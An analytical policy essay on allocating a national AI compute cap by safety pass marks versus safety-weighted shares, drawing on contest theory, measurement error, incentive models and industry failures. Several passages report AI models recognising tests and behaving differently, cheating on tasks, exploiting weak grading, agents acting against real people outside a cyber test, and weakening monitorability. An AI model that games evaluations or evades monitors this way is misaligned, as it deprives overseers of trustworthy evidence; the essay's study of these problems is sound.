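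A regulator using weighted shares can get more effort from developers by raising each score to a higher power *R* before calculating the shares. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, give the result for two players. Each spends *V* × *R* ÷ 4, where *V* is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, each player spends 25 at *R* = 1 and 50 at *R* = 2, when their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

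For four equal developers, the same calculation gives 18.75 × *R* points each. A power of 4/3 produces 25 points each, the same as the best pass mark. This weakens the case for pass marks, because 4/3 depends only on the number of developers, so a regulator could choose it without knowing what safety work costs or what compute is worth.

At a power of 4/3, however, every developer only just breaks even, so one with slightly higher costs than the others would drop out. A power of 1.2 would leave room for small cost differences and still give 22.5 points each.

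Much steeper weights make behaviour unpredictable. Squaring the scores of four equal developers would imply that each spends 37.5 points, a total of 150 on an allowance worth 100. Any of them would do better to quit. But if the others quit, the last one could take the whole allowance by spending almost nothing, so quitting isn't stable either. Baye and colleagues show that in the two-player game, players with such steep rewards choose their effort at random, and that on average they never spend more than the prize is worth.

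In an earlier experiment by Millner and Pratt, pairs of people competed for $8. The two players together spent 56 percent of the prize with *R* = 1 and 84 percent with the steeper rewards of *R* = 3. The simple formula predicts 150 percent for *R* = 3, so steeper rewards increased effort far less than expected.

The most unequal way to divide the allowance is to give all of it to the safest developer. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that when each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last, a single prize for the winner gets the most effort from a fixed budget. With less extreme divisions, making prizes more unequal can encourage or deter effort, depending on how common efficient competitors are. A government would have other reasons not to give one company the entire national allowance.

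### When good results raise the mark

A regulator that doesn't know developers' costs could try to learn them by starting with a low threshold and raising it whenever developers pass easily, but developers would anticipate the increases.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes basing future targets partly on current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A firm that does well today earns a reward but gets a harder target tomorrow, so it has a reason to hold back. The planner can't just order the right amount of output, because the firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce, as *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out.

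Suppose a point costs each of the four developers 0.5, but the regulator believes it costs 1 and sets a pass mark of 20. Each developer spends 10 for compute worth 25 and keeps 15. If their results reveal the true cost and the regulator raises the mark to 40, each keeps only 5 in every later year. All four are therefore better off if none of them reveals that the cost has fallen.

A developer has the opposite interest if it is the only one with low costs. If the other three still pay 1 per point, a mark of 40 leaves room for only two developers. The low-cost developer then spends 20 for compute worth 50 and keeps 30, twice as much as before. It would want to show off its results and lobby for a higher mark. The ratchet is therefore most harmful when safety work becomes cheaper for the whole industry at once, as it would after a new method is published.

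Weighted shares give developers less reason to hold back on safety for fear of a higher pass mark. The design has no pass mark to raise, and a harder test that lowers every score by a quarter leaves all the shares the same. A developer that holds back loses compute to its competitors.

The evidence on the ratchet effect comes from employment and is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Developers under a national cap could get compute from only one regulator, so they might not benefit from such competition. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, warn that the tests in earlier research can detect the effect where there is none.

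### An auction that rewards exceeding the mark

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) compares a bare pass mark with a graded reward in AI regulation, and proposes a pass mark with a bonus. Two of the team, Bornstein and Bedi, also wrote the cap-and-trade proposal, but the auction scheme regulates model releases and has no compute cap.

The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, where compliance could mean safety, fairness or another measure. Developers spend money to make their models compliant, then submit them. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and pairs up the rest at random. Every model that passes may go on sale, and the more compliant one in each pair also earns its developer a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an "all-pay" auction because developers who lose can't recover what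 they spent.

Theorem 1 covers the pass mark alone. Let *p* be the cost of just meeting the minimum. A developer spends exactly *p* if selling the model is worth more than *p*, and otherwise doesn't submit a model. This is the same result as for the perfectly measured pass mark above.

Theorem 2 adds the premium. Let *v* be what the premium is worth to a developer, and let *F*(*v*) be the fraction of developers that value it less. The developer's best spending is

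*p* + *v* × *F*(*v*) − (the area under *F* from 0 to *v*).

The middle term is the premium the developer can expect, given that it outspends every developer that values the premium less. The last term is the part of that premium it keeps as profit. Suppose developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the minimum, *p*, is 0.5. A developer that values the premium at 0.3 beats 60 percent of the others, so its expected premium is 0.18. It keeps 0.09 and spends the other 0.09 on compliance above the minimum, for a total of 0.59. Any developer that values the premium at all spends more than *p*.

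Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction increases spending on compliance by more than 20 percent and participation by more than 15 percent. They calculated both figures by putting assumed distributions of values into their equilibrium formulas, without testing companies or human players. A separate simulation with 100,000 trials confirmed that a developer can't gain by departing from the formula, which checks the mathematics but not how companies behave. The increase in spending also depends on how expensive the minimum is. If developers' total values and the premium's share of them are both evenly distributed, the formula gives extra spending of about 19 percent when *p* is 0.25, 12 percent when it is 0.5 and 10 percent when it is 0.75.

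The comparison also gives the auction an advantage, because the premium is added to everything developers would get under the pass mark alone. A fairer test would give out the same total premium under both designs. Since half the developers win the premium, the regulator could instead give half a premium to everyone who passes. A developer that values the full premium at 0.3 would then gain 0.15, compared with a profit of 0.09 from the auction. In this example, the flat bonus would therefore attract more participants, so the 15 percent gain does not support grading. The result about exceeding the minimum still holds, because a flat bonus gives developers no reason to do so.

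Under a compute cap, the bonus would have to come out of the allowance. The more compute the regulator kept for the bonus, the less a developer would get for merely passing, and some developers that would have passed might then drop out.

The most important assumption is that spending more always buys more compliance. Bornstein and colleagues support it with one case study, in which they trained image classifiers to recognise gender and varied the racial balance of the training data. As the minority group's share of the data rose from 5 to 50 percent, a standard measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. More data costs more, so in this case spending more did improve fairness. But the researchers knew what the problem was and how to fix it. Nobody has a comparable method for making a frontier model less likely to deceive its developers, and a company could spend a great deal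 on that without success.

The model also assumes that the regulator sees each developer's true level of compliance. Bornstein and colleagues argue that such evaluation is feasible, citing the expert grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives AI companies, but they leave the design of a realistic procedure to future work. Until one exists, "compliance" in the theorems can only mean whatever the regulator measures. Both theorems would still hold if fuller paperwork were the cheapest way to raise the regulator's score, but the premium would then reward paperwork.

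## How finely can a developer's safety be measured, and at what cost?

A pass mark needs much less measurement than a weighted share, because the regulator needs precision only for developers close to the mark. Today's measures of AI safety might support a few coarse judgements, but they are too rough for a rule in which every point changes how much compute a developer gets.

### What an error does to the shares

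In the four-developer example, the scores are 80, 70, 60 and 40, and the second developer's weighted share is 28 units. If evaluators overrate it by 5 points, its share becomes 100 × 75 ÷ 255, or 29.4 units, and the other three together lose 1.4 units. In the AI 2040 scenario, 1.4 percent of the cap would be about 70 million H100-equivalents. Under a pass mark of 50 with equal parts, the same error would not change any developer's share, because the second developer passes with either score.

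An error that crosses the pass mark does far more damage. If the third developer deserves 52 and evaluators give it 47, it loses 33.3 units, a third of the allowance, compared with 1.7 units under weighting.

Weighting therefore produces much smaller but more frequent errors than a pass mark. Suppose luck moves every score up or down by about 5 points, following the bell curve used earlier. The third developer, whose true score is 60, would get a weighted share that is wrong by 1.4 units in an average year. Under the pass mark, it would fail about 2 percent of the time and lose its whole share, but its error averaged over many years would be about 0.9 units, which is smaller than under weighting.

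This comparison makes the pass mark look better than it is, because the third developer is 10 points away from it. Developers that do only enough to pass will be closer. In the earlier example with a mark of 15, each developer aimed for an 88 percent chance of passing. With four such developers, at least one would fail by chance in about 40 percent of years.

Precision also takes a lot of testing. Suppose the score is the percentage of test situations in which a model behaves safely, and each situation is an independent trial. Let *p* be the true score as a fraction and *m* the acceptable margin of error. For 95 percent confidence, the regulator needs roughly

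*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 ÷ *m*)²

trials. Under a pass mark, *m* can be as wide as the gap between the developer and the mark.

| Developer | True score | Trials to place it above or below 50 | Trials to know its score within 5 points | Trials to know its score within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 7 | 250 | 6,100 |
| Second | 70 | 20 | 320 | 8,100 |
| Third | 60 | 90 | 370 | 9,200 |
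| Fourth | 40 | 90 | 370 | 9,200 |

Testing developers against the pass mark takes about 210 trials in total, compared with about 1,300 to score them to within 5 points and about 32,600 to within 1 point. This advantage disappears for a developer near the mark. One with a true score of 51 would need about 9,600 trials just to show that it passes.

Running more trials only reduces the effect of luck on a developer's score. If the test measures the wrong thing, the score will still be wrong however many times the regulator runs it.

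### Catastrophes are too rare to count

A company's record contains almost no evidence about the most important risk, catastrophe, so any usable safety score has to rest on proxies. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative ceiling of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per company per month. To show with 95 percent confidence that a company is below that ceiling, from its record alone, a regulator would have to watch it for 298 months without a catastrophe. That is almost 25 years, and the company's models would have changed completely in that time.

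Trucking is an analogous case where the regulator has far more data. The US regulator scores companies from 0 to 100 by ranking them on how often inspectors catch them breaking safety rules. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, checked these scores against later crashes. It covered nearly 315,000 companies, which had about 120,000 crashes in 18 months.

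Even with that many crashes, GAO could not validate most of the proxies. Of roughly 750 rules, 593 had each been broken by less than 1 percent of companies. Violations of 13 rules had some association with crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and violations of only two had a substantial and reliable association in all the tests.

Most companies also had too little data for a reliable comparison. About two thirds ran fewer than four vehicles. GAO found that violation rates generally became more precise at around 10 to 20 observations, but the regulator scored companies on their drivers' working hours after only three inspections. In that category, 91 percent of scored companies with three or four inspections exceeded the threshold for intervention, compared with 32 percent of those with more than 2,000. GAO saw this pattern as a sign that the method systematically gave worse scores to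 companies with fewer inspections, though small companies may in fact be more dangerous. The scores were also relative, so an unreliable figure for one company raised or lowered the scores of others, just as an unreliable safety score for one developer would change other developers' shares of compute.

The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), reported that its parent department had significant concerns about GAO's analysis, above all about the stricter data requirement. That requirement does involve a trade-off, because GAO's alternative identified dangerous companies better but scored fewer companies. According to GAO, FMCSA later withdrew a proposed rule that would have used the scores to help decide whether a company was fit to operate. FMCSA had described the scores' main purpose as a general radar screen for deciding where to intervene, a much less demanding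 use than dividing a national allowance.

A compute regulator would have only a handful of developers, so it could examine each one much more closely than a roadside inspector examines a truck. But it would have no equivalent of the 120,000 crashes to check its proxies against.

### The best-known scorecard

The nearest thing to a safety score for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, director of an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains they knew about on an American school scale,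 from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index to put reputational pressure on companies, and did not design it to divide compute. Using it that way as an experiment shows how much the division depends on the details of the scale. The last two columns below show 100 units of compute divided in proportion to the Index scores, first as published and then with one point added to each score, as if an F were worth 1.

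| Company | Grade | Index score | Weighted share | Share if F were worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 17.5 | 14.7 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

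Adding a point to every score changes no company's rank and none of the differences between companies, yet Mistral's share more than doubles. A weighted share assumes that a company with a score of 2 is in some sense twice as safe as one with a score of 1. Such ratios are meaningful for weights in kilograms, because zero kilograms means no weight, but not for school grades, because an F does not mean a complete absence of safety. With a pass mark, the regulator could add one point to the mark as well, and the same companies would pass.

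A pass mark has a different weakness on this scale, because one expert's grade could decide whether a company gets any compute. If the regulator required a C, or 2.0 points, Google DeepMind would pass by 0.01 and receive a third of the allowance. But if three experts graded each of the six domains and one of them lowered a single Google DeepMind grade from C to C-, the company's overall score would drop by 0.3 ÷ 3 ÷ 6, or about 0.017, and it would get nothing. A mark of 1.7 would be much less sensitive to such changes, because no company is within 0.3 points of it. But a regulator that chose the mark after seeing the scores would in effect be choosing which companies receive compute.

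The scores are also uncertain. The experts could weight the indicators in a domain as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistent grading. It could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public material and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. A low score can therefore mean that a company is careless or merely secretive. Some indicators, such as whether a company answered the survey, are only loosely related to risk.

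The Index's grades separate companies least in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems and is where a compute regulator would most need to tell them apart. Six of the nine companies received an F, and the other three got a D or D+. The experts may well be right that everyone is doing badly, but such grades would give a regulator little basis for fine distinctions.

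### Models can recognise a test

A regulator could rely less on companies' disclosures by testing their models directly. But models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

Recognising a test doesn't always make models look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. The tests covered long tasks in which the model had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest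 for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour made Claude Fable 5.2 look safer, as its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes the work as very tentative.

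If a safety score were 100 minus the cheating rate, that sentence would raise the newer model's score from 66 to 93 and the older one's from 43 to 47. With a pass mark of 50, the newer model would pass and the older one would fail with or without the sentence. With a pass mark of 80, the newer model would pass only with the sentence. Under weighting, the sentence would change the compute shares wherever the regulator set its cutoffs.

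Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Across a wider set of such tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it exploited flaws in the grading system of an ordinary programming task. Peralice tentatively concludes that the two models exploit weak grading to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps.

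*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs, both inside Claude Mythos 5.2 and in its behaviour, that the model recognised a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

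The distortion seems unlikely to change every developer's score by the same percentage, as it would have to for weighted shares to stay the same. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Two developers tested half a year apart could get different scores for that reason alone.

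Another approach is to watch what models do in actual use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked how well this works. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor, often another AI model, can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

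A safety score may become less accurate while the models it measures become more dangerous. If monitors record half as many incidents at a developer next year, its models may be behaving better or the monitors may be missing more. A regulator would have to recalibrate its score regularly, but there is no settled standard to use. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described best practice, which could later inform formal standards, as still to be established.

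### What auditors can count

Auditors can measure how a company uses its compute much more accurately than how safe it is. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every scheme for slowing AI needs such records, because a limit is of little use if auditors can't account for all the compute. A compute cap needs them too, so their cost doesn't favour either design.

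In the system Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job it runs, including who started it, which chips it used and for how many hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since a new chip does more work per hour than an old one. AI tools and human reviewers would then decide which jobs counted as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research.

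In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for research that doesn't advance capabilities, which includes safety work. After a shift away from capability research, the first share falls to 19 percent and the second rises to 11 percent.

Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. They also say they are not very confident in any single detail, and that the line between capability research and other research is hard to define.

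If the 6 percent error refers to a company's total compute, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 64 percent for capability research from one that uses 19 percent. But 6 points is more than the 4 percent that goes to other research in the example. A regulator that weighted shares by the fraction used for other research could not reliably rank a company at 4 percent below one at 11 percent.

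Even a perfect count would measure effort rather than safety, because a company can use a lot of compute on safety research that finds nothing useful. A company may also relabel other work as safety research, as the next section discusses.

### Who would do the measuring

The direct cost of reporting is probably affordable. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA, added up what Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore spent on reporting quality data to governments and rating organisations. In one year, staff spent an estimated 108,478 hours on 162 metrics, roughly the work of 54 full-time employees. Their time cost about $5.04 million, and payments to software and other vendors added $600,000. These figures exclude spending on improving quality.

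That comes to about $31,000 of staff time per metric. At the same rate, the Index's 37 indicators would cost each AI company about $1.2 million a year. The comparison with hospitals is only an analogy, and a serious test of whether a model deceives its users would surely cost more than a hospital statistic. Still, the amount is tiny for a company that trains frontier models. The study also found that metrics staff compiled from insurance claims cost about $37,600 each, while electronic ones cost about $1,900. Compute logs would be electronic too, which suggests that counting chip-hours could be much cheaper than having experts read safety documents.

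Qualified evaluators are harder to hire. AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security research, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. That pace might be enough to cover one or two systems a year from each of nine developers, but not to produce frequent scores that also covered every system a company used internally.

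Testing can also stop. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most work only around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A regulator that updated shares every quarter would have had to use old scores for that part of the test or leave it out.

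AI companies have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

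Assessors with this access can check claims that the Future of Life Institute has to take on trust, so they could judge one company much better. Turning their findings into comparable scores would be harder, because the two companies set different terms for access and publication, even for METR, which works with both. A regulator could impose common terms, but placing six people at each of nine companies would already require 54 assessors.

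With a pass mark, a regulator short of assessors could send most of them to the developers near the mark. Weighted shares require good evidence about every developer, because total compute is capped and a mistake about one developer's safety also changes how much the others receive.

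## Would developers reduce risk or only document it better?

Developers would probably both reduce risk and document it better, and the mix would depend mostly on what the regulator accepts as evidence. A pass-fail threshold limits how much they spend on looking safe, but a low threshold may lead to no real safety work. A safety-weighted share of compute keeps rewarding both real safety work and looking safe for as long as either raises the developer's score.

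The earlier comparison of incentives assumed that every point of safety score reflected a real reduction in risk. Without that assumption, a stronger incentive isn't necessarily better.

### Two ways to earn a point

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. An AI developer is in a similar position. It can reduce risk, for example by fixing a flaw in a model, or it can make the risk look smaller, for example by writing longer safety documents. Let *r* be the amount of real risk reduction and *p* the amount of presentation. The safety score is then

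*a* × *r* + *b* × *p*,

where *a* and *b* are the points the regulator gives, knowingly or not, for a unit of each. Suppose presentation is the easier way to score, with *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 2.

If different people do the real work and the presentation, doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. Suppose each job gets harder the more of it a developer does, so that *r* units of real work take *r*² ÷ 2 units of effort and *p* units of presentation take *p*² ÷ 2. A developer that values a point at *w* units of effort then does *w* × *a* units of real work and *w* × *b* units of presentation, where *a* and *b* are the points earned per unit of each. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a developer whose *w* is 1 does 1 unit of real work and 2 of presentation, and scores 5. When *w* is 2, all three figures double. The stronger reward reduces risk, but presentation still accounts for four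 fifths of the score and of the effort.

That waste limits how strong the reward should be. If a unit of real work is worth 10 to the public, and the public also cares about the staff time both jobs use up, the best value for *w* is

10 × *a* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²),

which is 2. If presentation earned no points, it would be 10. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) gives the general principle: the right strength depends on how closely the actions that raise the measure match the actions that serve the real goal. Past correlation is a poor guide to this. Companies with thorough safety documents may well be safer today, but that could change once documents earn compute.

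The outcome is worse if the same people do both the real safety work and the presentation. Suppose a developer has 10 safety staff and would put them all on real work if the regulator offered no reward, because it wants to avoid accidents. The first person's real work is worth 9.5 to the company, the second's 8.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the tenth. Each person on real work earns the company 1 point from the regulator, and each person on presentation earns it 2.

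| Value of a point to the developer | Staff on real work | Staff on presentation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A developer's safety score could double even as it stopped doing the work that reduces risk. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer facing this problem may do best to pay a fixed wage. The equivalent for compute would be to allocate a portion of the allowance regardless of score.

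In the short run, AI companies probably resemble the second case more than the first, because the researchers who understand a model's risks well enough to reduce them are also the ones who can write convincingly about them. A company can make the problem less severe over a few years by hiring more people.

### How each design pays for presentation

In the earlier four-developer model, the allowance is worth 100 and a point earned through real work costs 1. If developers can also earn unlimited points through presentation for 0.5 each, nobody does real work under either design, but they waste more under a weighted share. Each developer then spends 18.75 on presentation, for a total of 75. With a pass mark of 10 points, each spends 5 and stops, for a total of 20.

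The pass mark wastes less only because it is low. At a mark of 40, each developer would spend 20 on presentation, for a total of 80. A regulator that kept raising the mark because everyone passed easily would increase the waste.

Presentation probably can't earn unlimited points, because assessors stop being impressed at some stage. If it can earn each developer at most 10, the comparison changes:

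| Rule | Points from presentation | Points from real work | Spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted share | 10 | 8.75 | 13.75 |
| Pass mark of 25 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

A pass-fail threshold leads developers to do real safety work only if it is higher than the score they could get through good documentation alone, so the regulator has to estimate that score. Under a safety-weighted share, developers first earn the points they can get through documentation, then do real safety work to earn more, even if the regulator doesn't know how many points documentation can earn.

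Arms control offers an analogy for what happens when someone finds an easy way to satisfy a rule. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes the 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so the ban didn't cover them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better definition in 1979. LawAI also points out that an imprecise rule can still be worth having. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than a rule to drive safely.

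### When a score can draw out real work

A regulator can sometimes solve the problem by choosing the right combination of measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible. Its example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both. Cheating improves only the test result, and looking up answers online improves only the homework.

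They found that the teacher can get the student to study unless the student could do better on the measured results by shifting effort from studying to the other activities. If some reasonable grading rule works, a weighted sum of the results works too. A rule is reasonable if better results never lower the grade and there is always some improvement that would raise it.

An AI regulator might likewise look at test results and safety documents. Suppose an hour of real safety work improves both by 1 point. An hour of coaching a model for the tests improves only the test results, and an hour of polishing the documents improves only the documents.

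If an hour of real work earns 1 point on both measures, and an hour of coaching or polishing earns 3 points on only one, a developer can match an hour of real work with 20 minutes of each. That saves 20 minutes, so no weighting of the two measures will make the developer do real work. If coaching and polishing earn only 1.5 points an hour, matching an hour of real work takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. Real work can then be the better choice, but only if the regulator gives each measure between one third and two thirds of the weight. With all the weight on tests, for example, an hour of coaching earns 1.5 points and an hour of real work earns 1.

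More measures can help if each one takes separate effort to fake and real work improves them all. At 3 points an hour, faking four such measures would take 80 minutes, so an hour of real work would again be quicker. Adding a document that real work does nothing to improve makes the score easier to game.

The result assumes that every improvement is rewarded, so it applies better to a weighted share than to a perfectly measured pass mark. A regulator can't use it to work out how many points an hour of coaching is worth, and developers know much more about that.

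### Four warnings from other industries

Several well-known failures show what scores and safety documents can miss. They are analogies, since none involved AI or compute.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had improved its injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. It had made a real improvement in personal safety, which it measured well, but had neglected the much bigger risk of process accidents.

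Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its executives a graded reward for safety. It made up a quarter of the formula for their cash bonuses and was based on the rate of recordable incidents and how severe incidents could have been. In April 2010 the rig exploded, killing 11 workers, nine of them Transocean employees. The company told shareholders that by these measures 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. Executives received about two thirds of their target safety bonus, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after public criticism. An incident rate counts a death the same as an injury that needs medical treatment, so a large company can have a low rate even in a year with a disaster. The case shows that a safety score can stay high through a catastrophe, though it doesn't show that the bonus contributed to the explosion.

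The Nimrod example involved a safety case, which is closer to what AI companies would submit. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and hadn't told its customer how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work when it shouldn't have. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

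From 2000 to 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme rewarded factories and other sites for going beyond legal requirements. Sites that met the entry requirements and promised further improvements got public recognition and fewer routine inspections. In 2007 the agency's inspector general found that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments, though most did better than average for their industry on compliance and toxic releases. The programme had no measures that could show whether it was achieving its goals. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, concluded that members stood out more for their interest in dealing with the government and the public than for their environmental results.

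Performance Track had a threshold for entry and Transocean had a sliding scale, so neither design avoids the problem. Nimrod is the most worrying example for AI because an outside expert had checked the document, and independent review does little if the reviewer also expects the answer to be "safe".

### Would an AI safety case be any better?

Supporters of safety cases argue that writing one can itself reduce risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, and that arguing explicitly that a system is safe is a good way to stress-test the risks. A developer that can't complete the argument may discover a problem it had overlooked. But this benefit depends on the developer being willing to find problems, and rewarding it for a finished case makes it less willing.

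In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) closely tracked models' general abilities and the compute used to train them. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. If weighted shares were based on such benchmarks, developers with the most capable models would get the most compute, use it to train more capable models, and score higher again the next year.

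That study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old and companies have since started publishing whole reports on their models' risks. These reports can have gaps that no benchmark would reveal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* covers one threat, in which harmful goals spread among copies of a model while it is in use. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model combined its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control, but didn't mention this threat. Anthropic's report on Mythos included an analysis of it that Redwood Research considers largely good, but the later sections, including those on overall risk, never referred to it.

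A regulator that gave points for each threat a report covered would rate Anthropic's report above Meta's. That ranking seems fair, but a company would earn the points for discussing a threat whether or not the discussion affected its decisions.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the company used the term "risk report" because, in other fields, "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods based on decades of experience and accident statistics, which AI safety doesn't have yet. After the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave similarly recommended that the armed forces speak of "risk cases" and keep them short.

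Westover goes further and argues that a rule based on AI safety cases would do harm. Under the rule Westover has in mind, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model wouldn't cause harm or escape control, or stop development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement. There would also be great pressure to keep going, so they would tend to approve. Companies would then carry on as dangerously as before, but with "a stamp of approval".

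Westover also objects that a case for each model leaves out other dangers. A company with poor security could lose its methods to thieves even if it never deployed a dangerous model. A rule that stops development only when danger is close may also stop it too late. Westover would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research, or stop them from using recent models for that research.

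The best reply comes from the same group, the AI Futures Project. In August, three months before Westover's post, it pointed out that limits on research compute give developers no credit for expensive safeguards. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, slowing down helps, but the company should above all withdraw the model until it has a remedy. Case-by-case assessment can reward a company for doing that, for paying to monitor its AI agents, or for choosing a safer method that is ten times less efficient.

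elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also prefers blocking the internal use of models to shifting compute away from research, mostly as part of a system of risk assessment.

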